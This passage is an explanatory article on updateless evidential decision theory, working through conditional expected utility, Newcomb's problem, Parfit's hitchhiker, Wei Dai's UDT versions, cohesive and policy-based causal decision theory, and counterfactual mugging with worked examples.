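# Updateless evidential decision theory: choosing policies by conditional expected utility

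## Conditional expected utility, prediction and updating

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is one of the main theories of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Under EDT, a rational agent takes the act that would lead someone who learned of it to expect the best result. Updateless evidential decision theory is a family of variants in which the agent ranks plans or planned responses by the same standard, but using the beliefs it held before it observed anything. These variants differ from ordinary EDT mainly in problems where someone can predict the agent's choices and acts on the prediction.

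### Probability and conditional expected utility

Probability here means an agent's degree of confidence. An agent can be 70% confident of rain without knowing how often it has rained on days like this one. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed traces this notion, and the method of measuring it, to a paper that Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. A possible world is a complete description of how things go, including the agent's own choice. The agent spreads its confidence over the possible worlds and assigns a utility to each. Its prior, written p, is its probability distribution over worlds before it makes any of the observations in a problem.

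Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she doesn't. Suppose also that, before thinking it over, she gives herself an even chance of studying. Four worlds then cover the case:

| World | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
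| She studies and passes | 0.45 | 1 |
| She studies and fails | 0.05 | −8 |
| She doesn't study and passes | 0.10 | 5 |
| She doesn't study and fails | 0.40 | −2 |

We find the conditional probability of one statement given another by discarding the worlds where the second is false and taking the first statement's share of the remaining probability. In symbols, p(S | A) = p(S and A) / p(A). The probability that she passes, given that she studies, is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

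Conditional expected utility works the same way. E[u | A] is the average utility over the worlds in which A is true, weighted by probability:

E[u | she studies] = (0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × −8) / 0.50 = 0.1

E[u | she doesn't study] = (0.10 × 5 + 0.40 × −2) / 0.50 = −0.6

So she should study. The even chance she gave to studying doesn't affect either figure. With a 10% chance, the first two probabilities and the number she divides them by would all shrink by the same factor. But with a chance of exactly zero, the division would be undefined.

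Not studying is better both if she passes (5 against 1) and if she fails (−2 against −8). This doesn't show that she should skip studying, because her chance of passing depends on whether she studies.

The definition doesn't require A to be an act. Richard Jeffrey, who set out this way of valuing options in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, makes this point in a later chapter, *Decision*. By this measure, a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they can't control the weather. Any statement with a probability above zero has a conditional expected utility, including statements about what kind of agent one is or what plan one follows.

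### The evidential rule and its rival

Write o for what the agent has observed and a for an act open to it. Evidential decision theory is then the rule:

choose the a that maximises E[u | o, a].

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states the rule in this form and adds that the agent skips any act with probability zero. Because the agent conditions on o before comparing acts, "updateful EDT" is a convenient name for the usual theory when we need to distinguish it from the updateless variants.

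Its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), evaluates an act only by what it would cause, so anything the act cannot influence keeps the same probability whichever act the agent considers. The two theories agree about the student, since studying causes passing. They can disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of that kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this, and the contents can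 no longer change.

Let utility equal dollars. If the agent takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it and the million is probably there. If the agent takes both, the opaque box is probably empty:

E[u | one box] = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

E[u | both boxes] = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes one box, which has a much higher conditional expected utility. The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If its accuracy is R, one-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, or equivalently when R is above 50.05%. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the general result that, for any predictor better than blind guessing, a large enough prize in the opaque box makes one-boxing the evidential choice.

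Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets two requirements for a predictor that is "right 99% of the time". First, it must be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. High overall accuracy is not enough, because if 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts "both" is right 99% of the time but never fills the opaque box, so the one-boxer gets nothing. Second, nothing the agent privately knows should change the figure. An evidential agent conditions on everything it has observed, even a headache or a half-remembered argument for taking both boxes, and the calculation above holds only if the figure is still 99% after that conditioning.

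Under the causal theory the agent takes both boxes. The million is either there or not, and in either case both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. This argument has the same form as the student's bad argument for not studying, but here the causal theorist can point out that the choice doesn't affect whether the million is there. Schwarz sharpens the argument by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent has no reason to wait for the advice.

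Defenders of taking one box point out that two-boxers keep ending up with $1,000, while one-boxers keep ending up with a million. Causal theorists reply that the one-boxers were lucky to have better boxes in front of them and did not show better judgement. Business-class passengers are likewise richer than the rest of the plane, but not because they fly business class. Neal notes that there is still no consensus after 57 years. He thinks that taking both boxes is right in any version that people could actually stage, and that taking one is right only when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, because the agent then cannot tell whether it is the simulation.

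EDT also has trouble in cases without predictors. Suppose smoking does no harm, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. In Schwarz's figures, cancer subtracts 10 units of utility and smoking adds 1, and the chance of cancer is 80% given that one smokes and 20% given that one doesn't. Smoking then has a conditional expected utility of −7 and abstaining has −2, so the evidential agent abstains, giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about its genes. Many people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem find this absurd. Refinements of EDT by Ellery Eells and by Jeffrey let the agent smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same refinements make it take both boxes.

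### Learning something, and changing one's mind about a plan

When an agent observes o, the standard way to revise its beliefs is to condition on o. The agent rules out every world where o is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to one. Suppose a teacher shares the student's probabilities and then hears that the student passed. The teacher rules out the two worlds where the student failed. The remaining worlds have a total probability of 0.55, of which 0.45 belongs to the world where the student studied, so the teacher's confidence that the student studied rises from 50% to about 82%.

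This is the right procedure only if the agent has become fully certain of o and its probabilities conditional on o have not changed, as Jeffrey explains in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. Real experience is often messier. Jeffrey describes walking down Broadway with his wife and gradually becoming sure that the man shaking hands was the mayor of New York, though there was no single statement he could have conditioned on. Decision theory puzzles mostly avoid this problem by stipulating that the agent is certain of what it observes, such as a full box or the contents of a letter.

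Conditioning can lead an agent to disagree with its own earlier plans. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* uses the term for a disagreement between an earlier and a later self about what the later self should do. For example, someone decides on Tuesday that if they buy whisky on Wednesday, they should not drink it until the weekend, but on Wednesday they buy it and drink it. Someone who doesn't want to swim on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday is not dynamically inconsistent, because their Tuesday preference was only about Tuesday.

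The familiar examples of dynamic inconsistency involve impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a saver who always plans to put money aside for retirement but, as each chance to save comes near, prefers one more small indulgence. The saver's wants change over time. But an agent whose wants stay the same can also become dynamically inconsistent, simply by learning something and conditioning on it correctly.

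Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent means to keep it. Death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Suppose the driver reads honest and dishonest promises equally well. From the desert, the two plans look like this:

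E[u | plan to pay] = 0.99 × −1,000 + 0.01 × −1,000,000 = −10,990

E[u | plan not to pay] = 0.99 × −1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Paying is by far the better plan. But once the agent is safely in the city, it has observed its own arrival, which rules out every world in which it died in the desert. Paying now leaves it at −1,000 and not paying leaves it at zero, so it keeps the money under both updateful EDT and the causal theory. Planning to pay was better only because it made the lift likely, and that advantage no longer counts once the agent conditions on having had the lift. An agent that foresees this in the desert cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will most likely leave it there.

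The same structure produces agents who pay to avoid information. In an exercise of Schwarz's, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 95% reliable and, just before the choice, threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, it will take both boxes, whatever it sees. Refusing to pay is therefore evidence that it will two-box, and hence that the box is empty, so refusing has an expected value of £51,000. Paying and then taking one box has an expected value of £950,000 minus the fee, or £850,000, so the agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, since a rational agent can always disregard information it would rather not have.

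How much any of this counts against a decision theory is disputed. One reply is that the agent's only trouble is that it cannot bind itself, that is, irrevocably commit to a course of action in advance. A contract with a large enough penalty would solve the hitchhiker's problem. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory along these lines for a different set of cases, arguing that some situations exploit rational agents who cannot bind themselves, and that this is no defect in the agents' rationality. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that the reply fails, and compares it to an older appeal to randomised choices that he finds faulty for similar reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to commit to something in advance, it is rational to act as though one had, even without a contract.

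### Uncertainty about what is already settled

So far the agent has been unsure about the world, such as whether a box is full or whether it will pass an exam. It can also be unsure about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a coin toss that nobody in the room saw with the question of whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Thought alone can't reveal how the coin fell, but it is enough to work out the digit. Most people haven't done that work, and until they do, 50% seems a sensible degree of confidence in either answer. Uncertainty about statements that proof or computation can settle is called logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

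Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This follows by mathematics alone from 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the digit as it is of the sum. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument requires the agent to give probability zero to its being a 7. Either way, the agent cannot give the natural answer of about 10%. The statistician L. J. Savage noticed the absurd practical consequence that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking later took up the problem.

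Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that does better. It treats its probabilities as market prices for shares that each pay $1 if a given statement is true. It sets these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the far digits of pi are as hard to predict as they look, the algorithm eventually gives about 10% to each possible value of such a digit. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it is far too slow to use.

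An agent that is a computer program can be in this position about its own choice. Its code and inputs determine what it will do, just as the definition of pi determines the digit, but the agent does not know what it will choose until it has finished deliberating. A predictor with a copy of the code and a faster computer could know first.

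## Choosing a whole policy before observing anything

A predictor that can run the agent's code can find out how it would respond to any input, including inputs the agent will never receive. The full table of these responses is the agent's policy, a function π that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The driver in the desert responds to one entry in that table, the action the agent would take on reaching the city.

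An agent can calculate expected utility conditional on a whole policy table or on a single line of it. This gives two updateless rules to compare with the usual theory.

Updateful EDT: on seeing o, choose the a that maximises E[u | o, a].

Single-response rule: on seeing o, choose the a that maximises E[u | my policy gives a at o].

Whole-policy rule: choose the π that maximises E[u | my policy is π], then on seeing o do π(o).

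All three rules start from the prior p. Under updateful EDT, the agent conditions on o, which excludes every world where o doesn't happen. Under the single-response rule, the agent uses o only to identify which line of the table to fill in. Worlds where o never happens stay in the average, because an agent can have a policy of paying in the city even in a world where it dies in the desert. Under the whole-policy rule, the agent uses o only at the end, to look up its response.

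Splitting the single-response formula by whether o occurs shows what it adds to the usual theory:

E[u | my policy gives a at o] = p(o | my policy gives a at o) × E[u | o, a] + p(not o | my policy gives a at o) × E[u | not o, my policy gives a at o]

For the hitchhiker in the city, updateful EDT uses only E[u | o, a], which favours keeping the money. The single-response agent weights that term by the probability of reaching the city (99% with a policy of paying, 1% without) and adds a second term for the cases where it dies in the desert. This gives the same expected utilities as the calculation made in the desert, so the agent pays after it arrives, even without a binding contract. If o is certain under every policy, the second term is zero and the single-response rule agrees with updateful EDT.

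The single-response rule also has a simple relation to the whole-policy rule:

E[u | my policy gives a at o] = Σ p(my policy is π | my policy gives a at o) × E[u | my policy is π]

The sum runs over all policies, so an agent choosing a single response averages over the policies it might turn out to have, weighted by its own guesses about what it would do in other situations. Under the whole-policy rule, the agent doesn't need these guesses because the policy it chooses specifies its response in every situation.

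*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the single-response formula to define UDT 1.0 and the whole-policy formula to define UDT 1.1, the first two versions of updateless decision theory. Both formulas refer to the policy they are meant to determine. This circularity is harmless because a program can contain a description of its own source code, which programmers call quining. The agent can therefore express "my policy gives a at o" in its own language, where it means roughly "I do a", and can be unsure whether this is true while it deliberates.

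### Wei Dai's two versions

Updateless decision theory began on the forum LessWrong in August 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed a "timeless decision theory" there but had not published it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) tried to build an alternative from ideas circulating on the forum.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that has access to its own source code. S receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. If S returns Y, every program that calls S with the input X gets Y. So do programs that call a different routine that always gives the same outputs as S, even if no signal passes between the two. Dai treats the physical world as a program of this kind, or as a list of candidate programs if the agent doesn't know which world it lives in. For each possible Y, the agent forms a probability distribution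 over the ways these programs might run, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

The agent never conditions on X. If a candidate program never calls S with X and its run doesn't otherwise depend on S's answer, it adds the same amount to every option's expected utility, so the agent can ignore it.

An updateless agent still learns from evidence when learning helps. In one of Dai's examples, balls are drawn one at a time from an urn holding five red and five white balls, and the agent must give the probability that each ball will be red. Its score for each ball is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. The best policy chosen before any draw gives a probability of 4/9 after one red ball, the same as conditioning would. What the agent says after a red ball has no effect on its score in the worlds where the first ball is white, so planning ahead and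 updating give the same answer.

This first version is flawed because S chooses its output for X alone. In 2010 Dai noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and has each choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Copy 1 considers what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worthless. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both options are worth $10. Either way, copy 1 is indifferent and falls back on a tie-break such as "take A". Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

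Dai's repair was to have the agent set its input aside, evaluate every possible table of inputs and outputs, pick the best one, and only then look up the input. The tables "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2" now tie for best. Both copies break the tie in the same way, but this time they land on the same table, which tells them to do different things. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the new version out as a formula. For each table f, the agent computes

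EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the ways the world programs might run and M(f, E) is the probability of E on the supposition that the agent implements f. No input appears anywhere in the calculation. An agent that remembers the best f never needs to compute another expected utility.

### Two buttons

Demski and colleagues show the same fault in a case where correlation between the two choices can help. An agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second time, and asks it to press again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Since it is sure to face both choices, updateful EDT and the single-response rule agree.

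Let q be the probability that the other press is green. If the agent treats the two presses as independent, then

E[u | green now] = 10q

E[u | red now] = 5(1 − q)

Green is better only if q is above 1/3. An agent that gives green a probability of 0.2 expects $2 from green and $4 from red, so it presses red. It reasons the same way at the other press, so it ends up with $5 and its doubt that it would press green proves correct.

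But the same program makes both presses, on nearly the same input, so an evidential agent has reason to treat each press as evidence about the other. Let each press have the same prior probability q of being green, and let c be the correlation between them. When c is positive we can think of it as the chance that one press simply repeats the other, with the two being independent the rest of the time. Then

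E[u | green now] = 10 × (c + (1 − c)q)

E[u | red now] = 5 × (c + (1 − c)(1 − q))

and green is better when q is above (1 − 2c) / (3(1 − c)).

| Correlation between the presses | The agent presses green if q is above |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the agent that gave green a probability of 0.2 now expects $5.20 from green and $4.40 from red, so it presses green. At correlations of 0.5 or more, it presses green for any q above zero. If nobody tells the agent which press it is making, the two observations are identical, so a single entry in its policy covers both presses and, as Demski and colleagues note, UDT 1.0 chooses green every time.

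Under the whole-policy rule, the agent chooses green both times as long as its prior gives that policy some probability above zero. Of the four policies, green both times is worth $10, red both times is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. Each policy specifies both presses, so neither q nor c enters the calculation.

Choosing a whole policy requires a much larger search. With 20 possible observations and two possible responses to each, a single-response agent compares two actions when it has to respond, while a whole-policy agent compares 1,048,576 policies. Demski and colleagues don't think anyone could build a powerful agent that settles its whole policy in one computation, so they prefer to work with UDT 1.0.

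### Cohesive decision theory

Choosing policies also has a history in academic philosophy. David Gauthier argued for something close to it in 1994, and Meacham arrived at it in 2010 from the debate about binding. In that debate, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had excused agents who do badly because they cannot bind themselves to future choices. That excuse would hold if no decision rule could do better without binding, but Meacham constructed one that does.

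Their leading case is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the rest, she does better by accepting the piece in front of her. Under both the causal and the evidential theory, she therefore accepts every piece and ends at 1 − 10 = −9. The single-response rule doesn't prevent this if she regards her choices as independent, because each acceptance still looks like a small gain. To avoid the loss, she has to compare whole plans. Accepting the first n pieces and then stopping is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This value keeps rising with n, so no n is best, and Meacham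 permits any plan that comes close enough to the limit.

His rule ranks "comprehensive strategies". A comprehensive strategy assigns an available act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's credences (its degrees of confidence) at the time, its utilities and its options. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

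Here w ranges over possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its current decision problem. What the agent has learned still affects its choice, because its current credences are part of the problem the strategy takes as input.

The colon in ic(w : CS) deliberately leaves open how the credence in w depends on CS. If we read ic(w : CS) as the probability of w conditional on CS, the formula becomes E[u | my strategy is CS] under the initial credences, which is the whole-policy rule with a richer kind of input. So cohesive decision theory has an evidential form, as Meacham says. For a causal form, he would use "imaging", which shifts the probability of each world to the nearest world where the agent follows CS.

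Meacham also offers a version for agents who no longer know their initial credences. It uses current utilities and averages over the initial credences the agent thinks it might have had. He finds it arbitrary to give special weight to the first credences a person happened to have. He would rather read ic as "ur-priors", the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence.

He admits that the theory has odd results of its own. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar, but expects that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. An evidential single-response agent would stay at home, because E[u | she goes] gives most of its weight to policies on which she goes and then drinks. The same uncertainty about one's other choices that cost the button-presser $5 therefore keeps this agent from drinking.

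### Objections to choosing policies

Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), a causal relative of these rules. It discusses several objections that also apply to evidential versions.

One objection is that an agent can't choose its policy, because its policy is simply what the agent is like. Barnett answers that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each made up of a problem and an act, so anyone who can choose the act in a problem is already choosing between policies that differ there. Another objection is that choosing a policy doesn't settle which act to choose now. An agent warned about Newcomb's problem in advance would like to become a one-boxer, but that doesn't help an agent already facing the boxes. Barnett replies that the theory still recommends an act in the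 problem at hand, and differs from its rivals only in how it calculates that act's expected utility.

A harder objection concerns past mistakes. In a case that Barnett calls Greaves' Gym, a membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Last year anyone could preregister for a $100 discount. The agent can't remember whether it did, and gives probability p to having done so. Signing up gains the agent $50 with the discount and loses it $50 without, so the expected value is 100p − 50 dollars, and the agent should sign up only if p is at least one half. But the best complete plan was to preregister and then sign up. An agent that always follows that plan will sign up even when it is 90% sure that it forgot to preregister, at an expected loss of $40.

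PCDT avoids this by counting two policies as different only if they differ about the act now in question. The chance of having preregistered is then p whether or not the agent signs up. Barnett defends this restriction by arguing that if the agent's policy had covered preregistration, the agent would know that it had preregistered, so an uncertain agent's policy did not cover that act. The argument seems right, but it makes PCDT a causal version of the single-response rule, not the whole-policy rule. A whole-policy agent needs a similar way to identify the choices its policy governs. Without one, it will sign up for the gym for the same reason that Meacham's drinker goes to the bar.

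Barnett also considers a case of Derek Parfit's in which being irrational is an advantage. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer influence him. If taking the drug is rational, it seems that a rational agent can want to be a different kind of agent. In Barnett's view, what the man does under the drug is part of the best policy and therefore rational. He needs the drug only because the robber, unlike Newcomb's predictor, has no other way to tell what his policy is.

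### Where causal and evidential policy rules part

PCDT and the evidential single-response rule share one formula except for a single operator:

Evidential: E[u | my policy gives a at o]

Causal: E[u | do(my policy gives a at o)]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's treatment of causation. To evaluate it, we set the policy, cut its links to its usual causes, and work out the effects. The probabilities of the policy's effects can change, but those of its causes stay the same. Both rules favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because Barnett treats the predictor's forecast as an effect of the agent's policy.

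The causal and evidential versions disagree when the policy and the outcome have a common cause, as with Schwarz's smoking gene. Conditioning on a policy gives the same figures as conditioning on the act, −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. Suppose the prior chance of smoking is 50%. If we intervene to set the policy, the chance of cancer stays at its overall level of 50%, so smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −5. The causal policy agent therefore smokes and the evidential one abstains, just as causal and evidential agents do when they choose single acts. Ranking policies before any observation does not by itself stop an evidential agent from giving up a benefit just to get good news. Barnett thinks this counts decisively for the causal version, but concedes that the causal agent would abstain too if the gene were part of what we mean by the agent's policy, and that where to draw the line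 "appears worryingly arbitrary".

The two rules can also give different answers when the agent has copies. In one example, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build a machine that runs it. In another version, the professor only tells the students to design an agent around their favourite decision theory, and they write the same algorithm by coincidence. In both versions, the machines then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

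Barnett identifies a policy with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's procedure. In the whiteboard story, that is the writing on the board, which causes both machines' moves. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the causal agent cooperates. In the other story, it is one student's design, which has no effect on the other student's machine. If that machine cooperates with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 2r + 1, so the causal agent defects. An evidential agent that is sure the two programs match cooperates in both stories, because the reason they match doesn't matter to it.

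### What UDT leaves open

None of this settles which kind of supposition updateless decision theory should use. Dai's agent needs a probability distribution over histories for each possible output, which Dai leaves to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". McAllister's M(f, E) is a similar placeholder. We could define the distribution by conditional probability, by causal intervention, or by some account of what would follow logically if the algorithm gave a certain output.

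*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) splits UDT into two ideas. The first is to choose policies instead of acts. The second is to suppose a change in the output of the agent's algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs, instead of a change in one physical act. Accepting only the first gives an updateless form of CDT.

They test that combination with a case of blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the updateless causal agent pays, because its decision cannot affect a copy taken earlier. If the agent instead supposes that its algorithm answers "refuse", it concludes that the copy refuses too and the blackmail never happens. Barnett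 disputes that the updateless causal agent pays, arguing that the agent's policy is its original source code, which influences the researcher through the copy. An agent using the evidential whole-policy rule can refuse without settling that dispute, if its prior treats its own refusal as strong evidence that the copy refuses.

Demski and colleagues fill the gap with ordinary conditional expectation because they read UDT as closer in spirit to evidential than to causal thinking. Soares and Fallenstein warn that this may bring back one of EDT's old difficulties, conditioning on a statement with probability zero, because an agent's algorithm has only one output and the agent will certainly not adopt any other policy.

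## Counterfactual mugging and the choice of prior

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an agent who pays gets nothing for the money, unlike the hitchhiker, who pays after being driven to the city. A predictor called Omega, which never errs or lies, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

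Nesov rules out several easy justifications for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract forcing it to pay. The offer will never come again. Anyone who believes that quantum events split the world into branches should assume that the coin landed tails in almost all of them, so the agent can't take comfort in a rich copy of itself in another branch. Yet before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

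One reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left at $100 each, and the seller calls while you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, picks the losing ticket, and later asks for his $100. Several readers thought you owe it to him. Others replied that Bob is a friend whose future favours are worth having, and that he might have given the winnings even to someone who wouldn't have paid him back. Neither point applies in Nesov's story.

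### What a policy of paying is worth

Demski and colleagues use smaller sums and swap the sides of the coin, and it is convenient to follow them. On heads, the predictor asks for $10. On tails, it pays $100 if the agent has a policy of paying on heads. Under the prior,

E[u | my policy is to pay on heads] = 0.5 × −10 + 0.5 × 100 = 45

E[u | my policy is to refuse on heads] = 0

Once the agent has seen heads and conditioned on it, paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth 0, so it refuses under updateful EDT. It pays under both updateless rules, which agree because the agent has only one choice to make.

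The hitchhiker's policy changed the chance of reaching the city. In counterfactual mugging, the chance of heads is one half under either policy, and the whole advantage of paying comes from the world where the predictor never asks for money. The agent therefore can't argue that paying helped bring about its situation, which is why the problem has become the standard test of updatelessness.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Let r be the chance of a reward on tails if the agent has a policy of paying, and f the chance if it has a policy of refusing. Then

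E[u | pay] = 0.5 × −10 + 0.5 × 100r

E[u | refuse] = 0.5 × 100f

and under the whole-policy rule the agent pays when 100(r − f) is greater than 10. If the predictor is right 60% of the time about both kinds of agent, r is 0.6 and f is 0.4, so paying is worth $25 and refusing $20. At 55% the two policies tie. A generous predictor that rewards 90% of payers and 90% of refusers gives the agent no reason to pay.

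A card game described in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure without any announced prediction. Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But Bob understands how she thinks, so if she would show a low card, he can infer that a hidden card is high. With a policy of showing low cards, she loses nothing half the time and a dollar the other half, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob's probability is one half and she loses 25 cents whichever card she draws. An updateless Alice therefore hides a low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents once she has drawn it.

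LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Counterfactual Mugging* (2023) also describes a symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands, while one that always refuses gets nothing, so refusing can't be defended here as the right choice for an agent that happened to lose the toss.

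But an updateful evidential agent may well pay in this version, because paying on heads is evidence that it would have paid on tails. If paying on one side raises the probability that it pays on the other by more than one percentage point, the expected gain exceeds the $100 it gives up. A causal agent that has seen the coin refuses, because its present act can't influence what it would have done on tails. In Nesov's original problem, this correlation can't help the evidential agent, because the predictor pays nothing on the side where it asks for money.

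### A coin of unknown bias

An updateless agent can respond to evidence in a counterfactual mugging, as it can in Dai's urn example. Demski and colleagues change the problem so that the coin may favour either side, with every degree of bias equally likely in the prior. Before the toss that counts, the predictor lets the agent watch n demonstration flips. If k of them land heads, the chance h of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If that toss lands tails, the predictor has to decide whether the agent would have paid, and what the agent should do depends on how the predictor decides this.

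Suppose first that the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after the demonstration flips it actually saw. Each run of flips is then a separate mugging with its own odds. A policy of paying after that run has an expected value, given the run, of

100(1 − h) − 10h

which is positive when h is below 10/11. The best policy pays below that threshold and refuses above it, just as if the agent had updated on the flips.

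Now suppose that the predictor averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total chance that the agent would have paid. If a run of flips has prior probability p(e), paying after it raises the chance of a reward by p(e) in every world where the coin lands tails, including worlds with quite different demonstrations. Tails has a prior probability of one half, so this adds 50p(e) to the policy's expected utility. The cost is 10h × p(e). Dividing by p(e) leaves a net gain of

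50 − 10h

and since h is never above 1, this is always at least 40.

| Demonstration flips | Chance of heads next | Value of paying if the predictor considers only these flips | Value of paying if it averages over all possible flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.500 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| 8 heads in 8 | 0.900 | $1.00 | $41.00 |
| 9 heads in 9 | 0.909 | $0.00 | $40.91 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 0.917 | −$0.83 | $40.83 |

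After ten heads in a row, the agent should refuse the first predictor and pay the second. Demski and colleagues conclude that under the whole-policy rule, the agent uses a piece of information exactly when the predictor takes that information into account in reasoning about the agent. More generally, if the agent's response to an observation has almost no bearing on how likely each observation is, or on how well things go after the other observations, it responds as an updateful agent would.

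### Where the one half comes from

All of this takes the prior as given. Writers on these puzzles usually take it from the story, where the coin is fair, so the prior gives each side one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where that one half comes from. In Nesov's story, the agent learns that there is a game and that it has lost at the same time, so it never knew about the predictor while still unsure of the coin. Before the predictor appeared, the agent would have given the game a tiny probability, if it had thought of it at all.

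The agent pays even if its prior gives the game only a tiny probability g, because a policy of paying is worth 45g and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. This argument assumes that nothing else in the prior depends on whether the agent pays and that the prior still treats the coin as undecided, but both assumptions can fail.

### A coin made of mathematics

The predictor can use the parity of the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument that the agent should pay even if it has worked out the digit itself.

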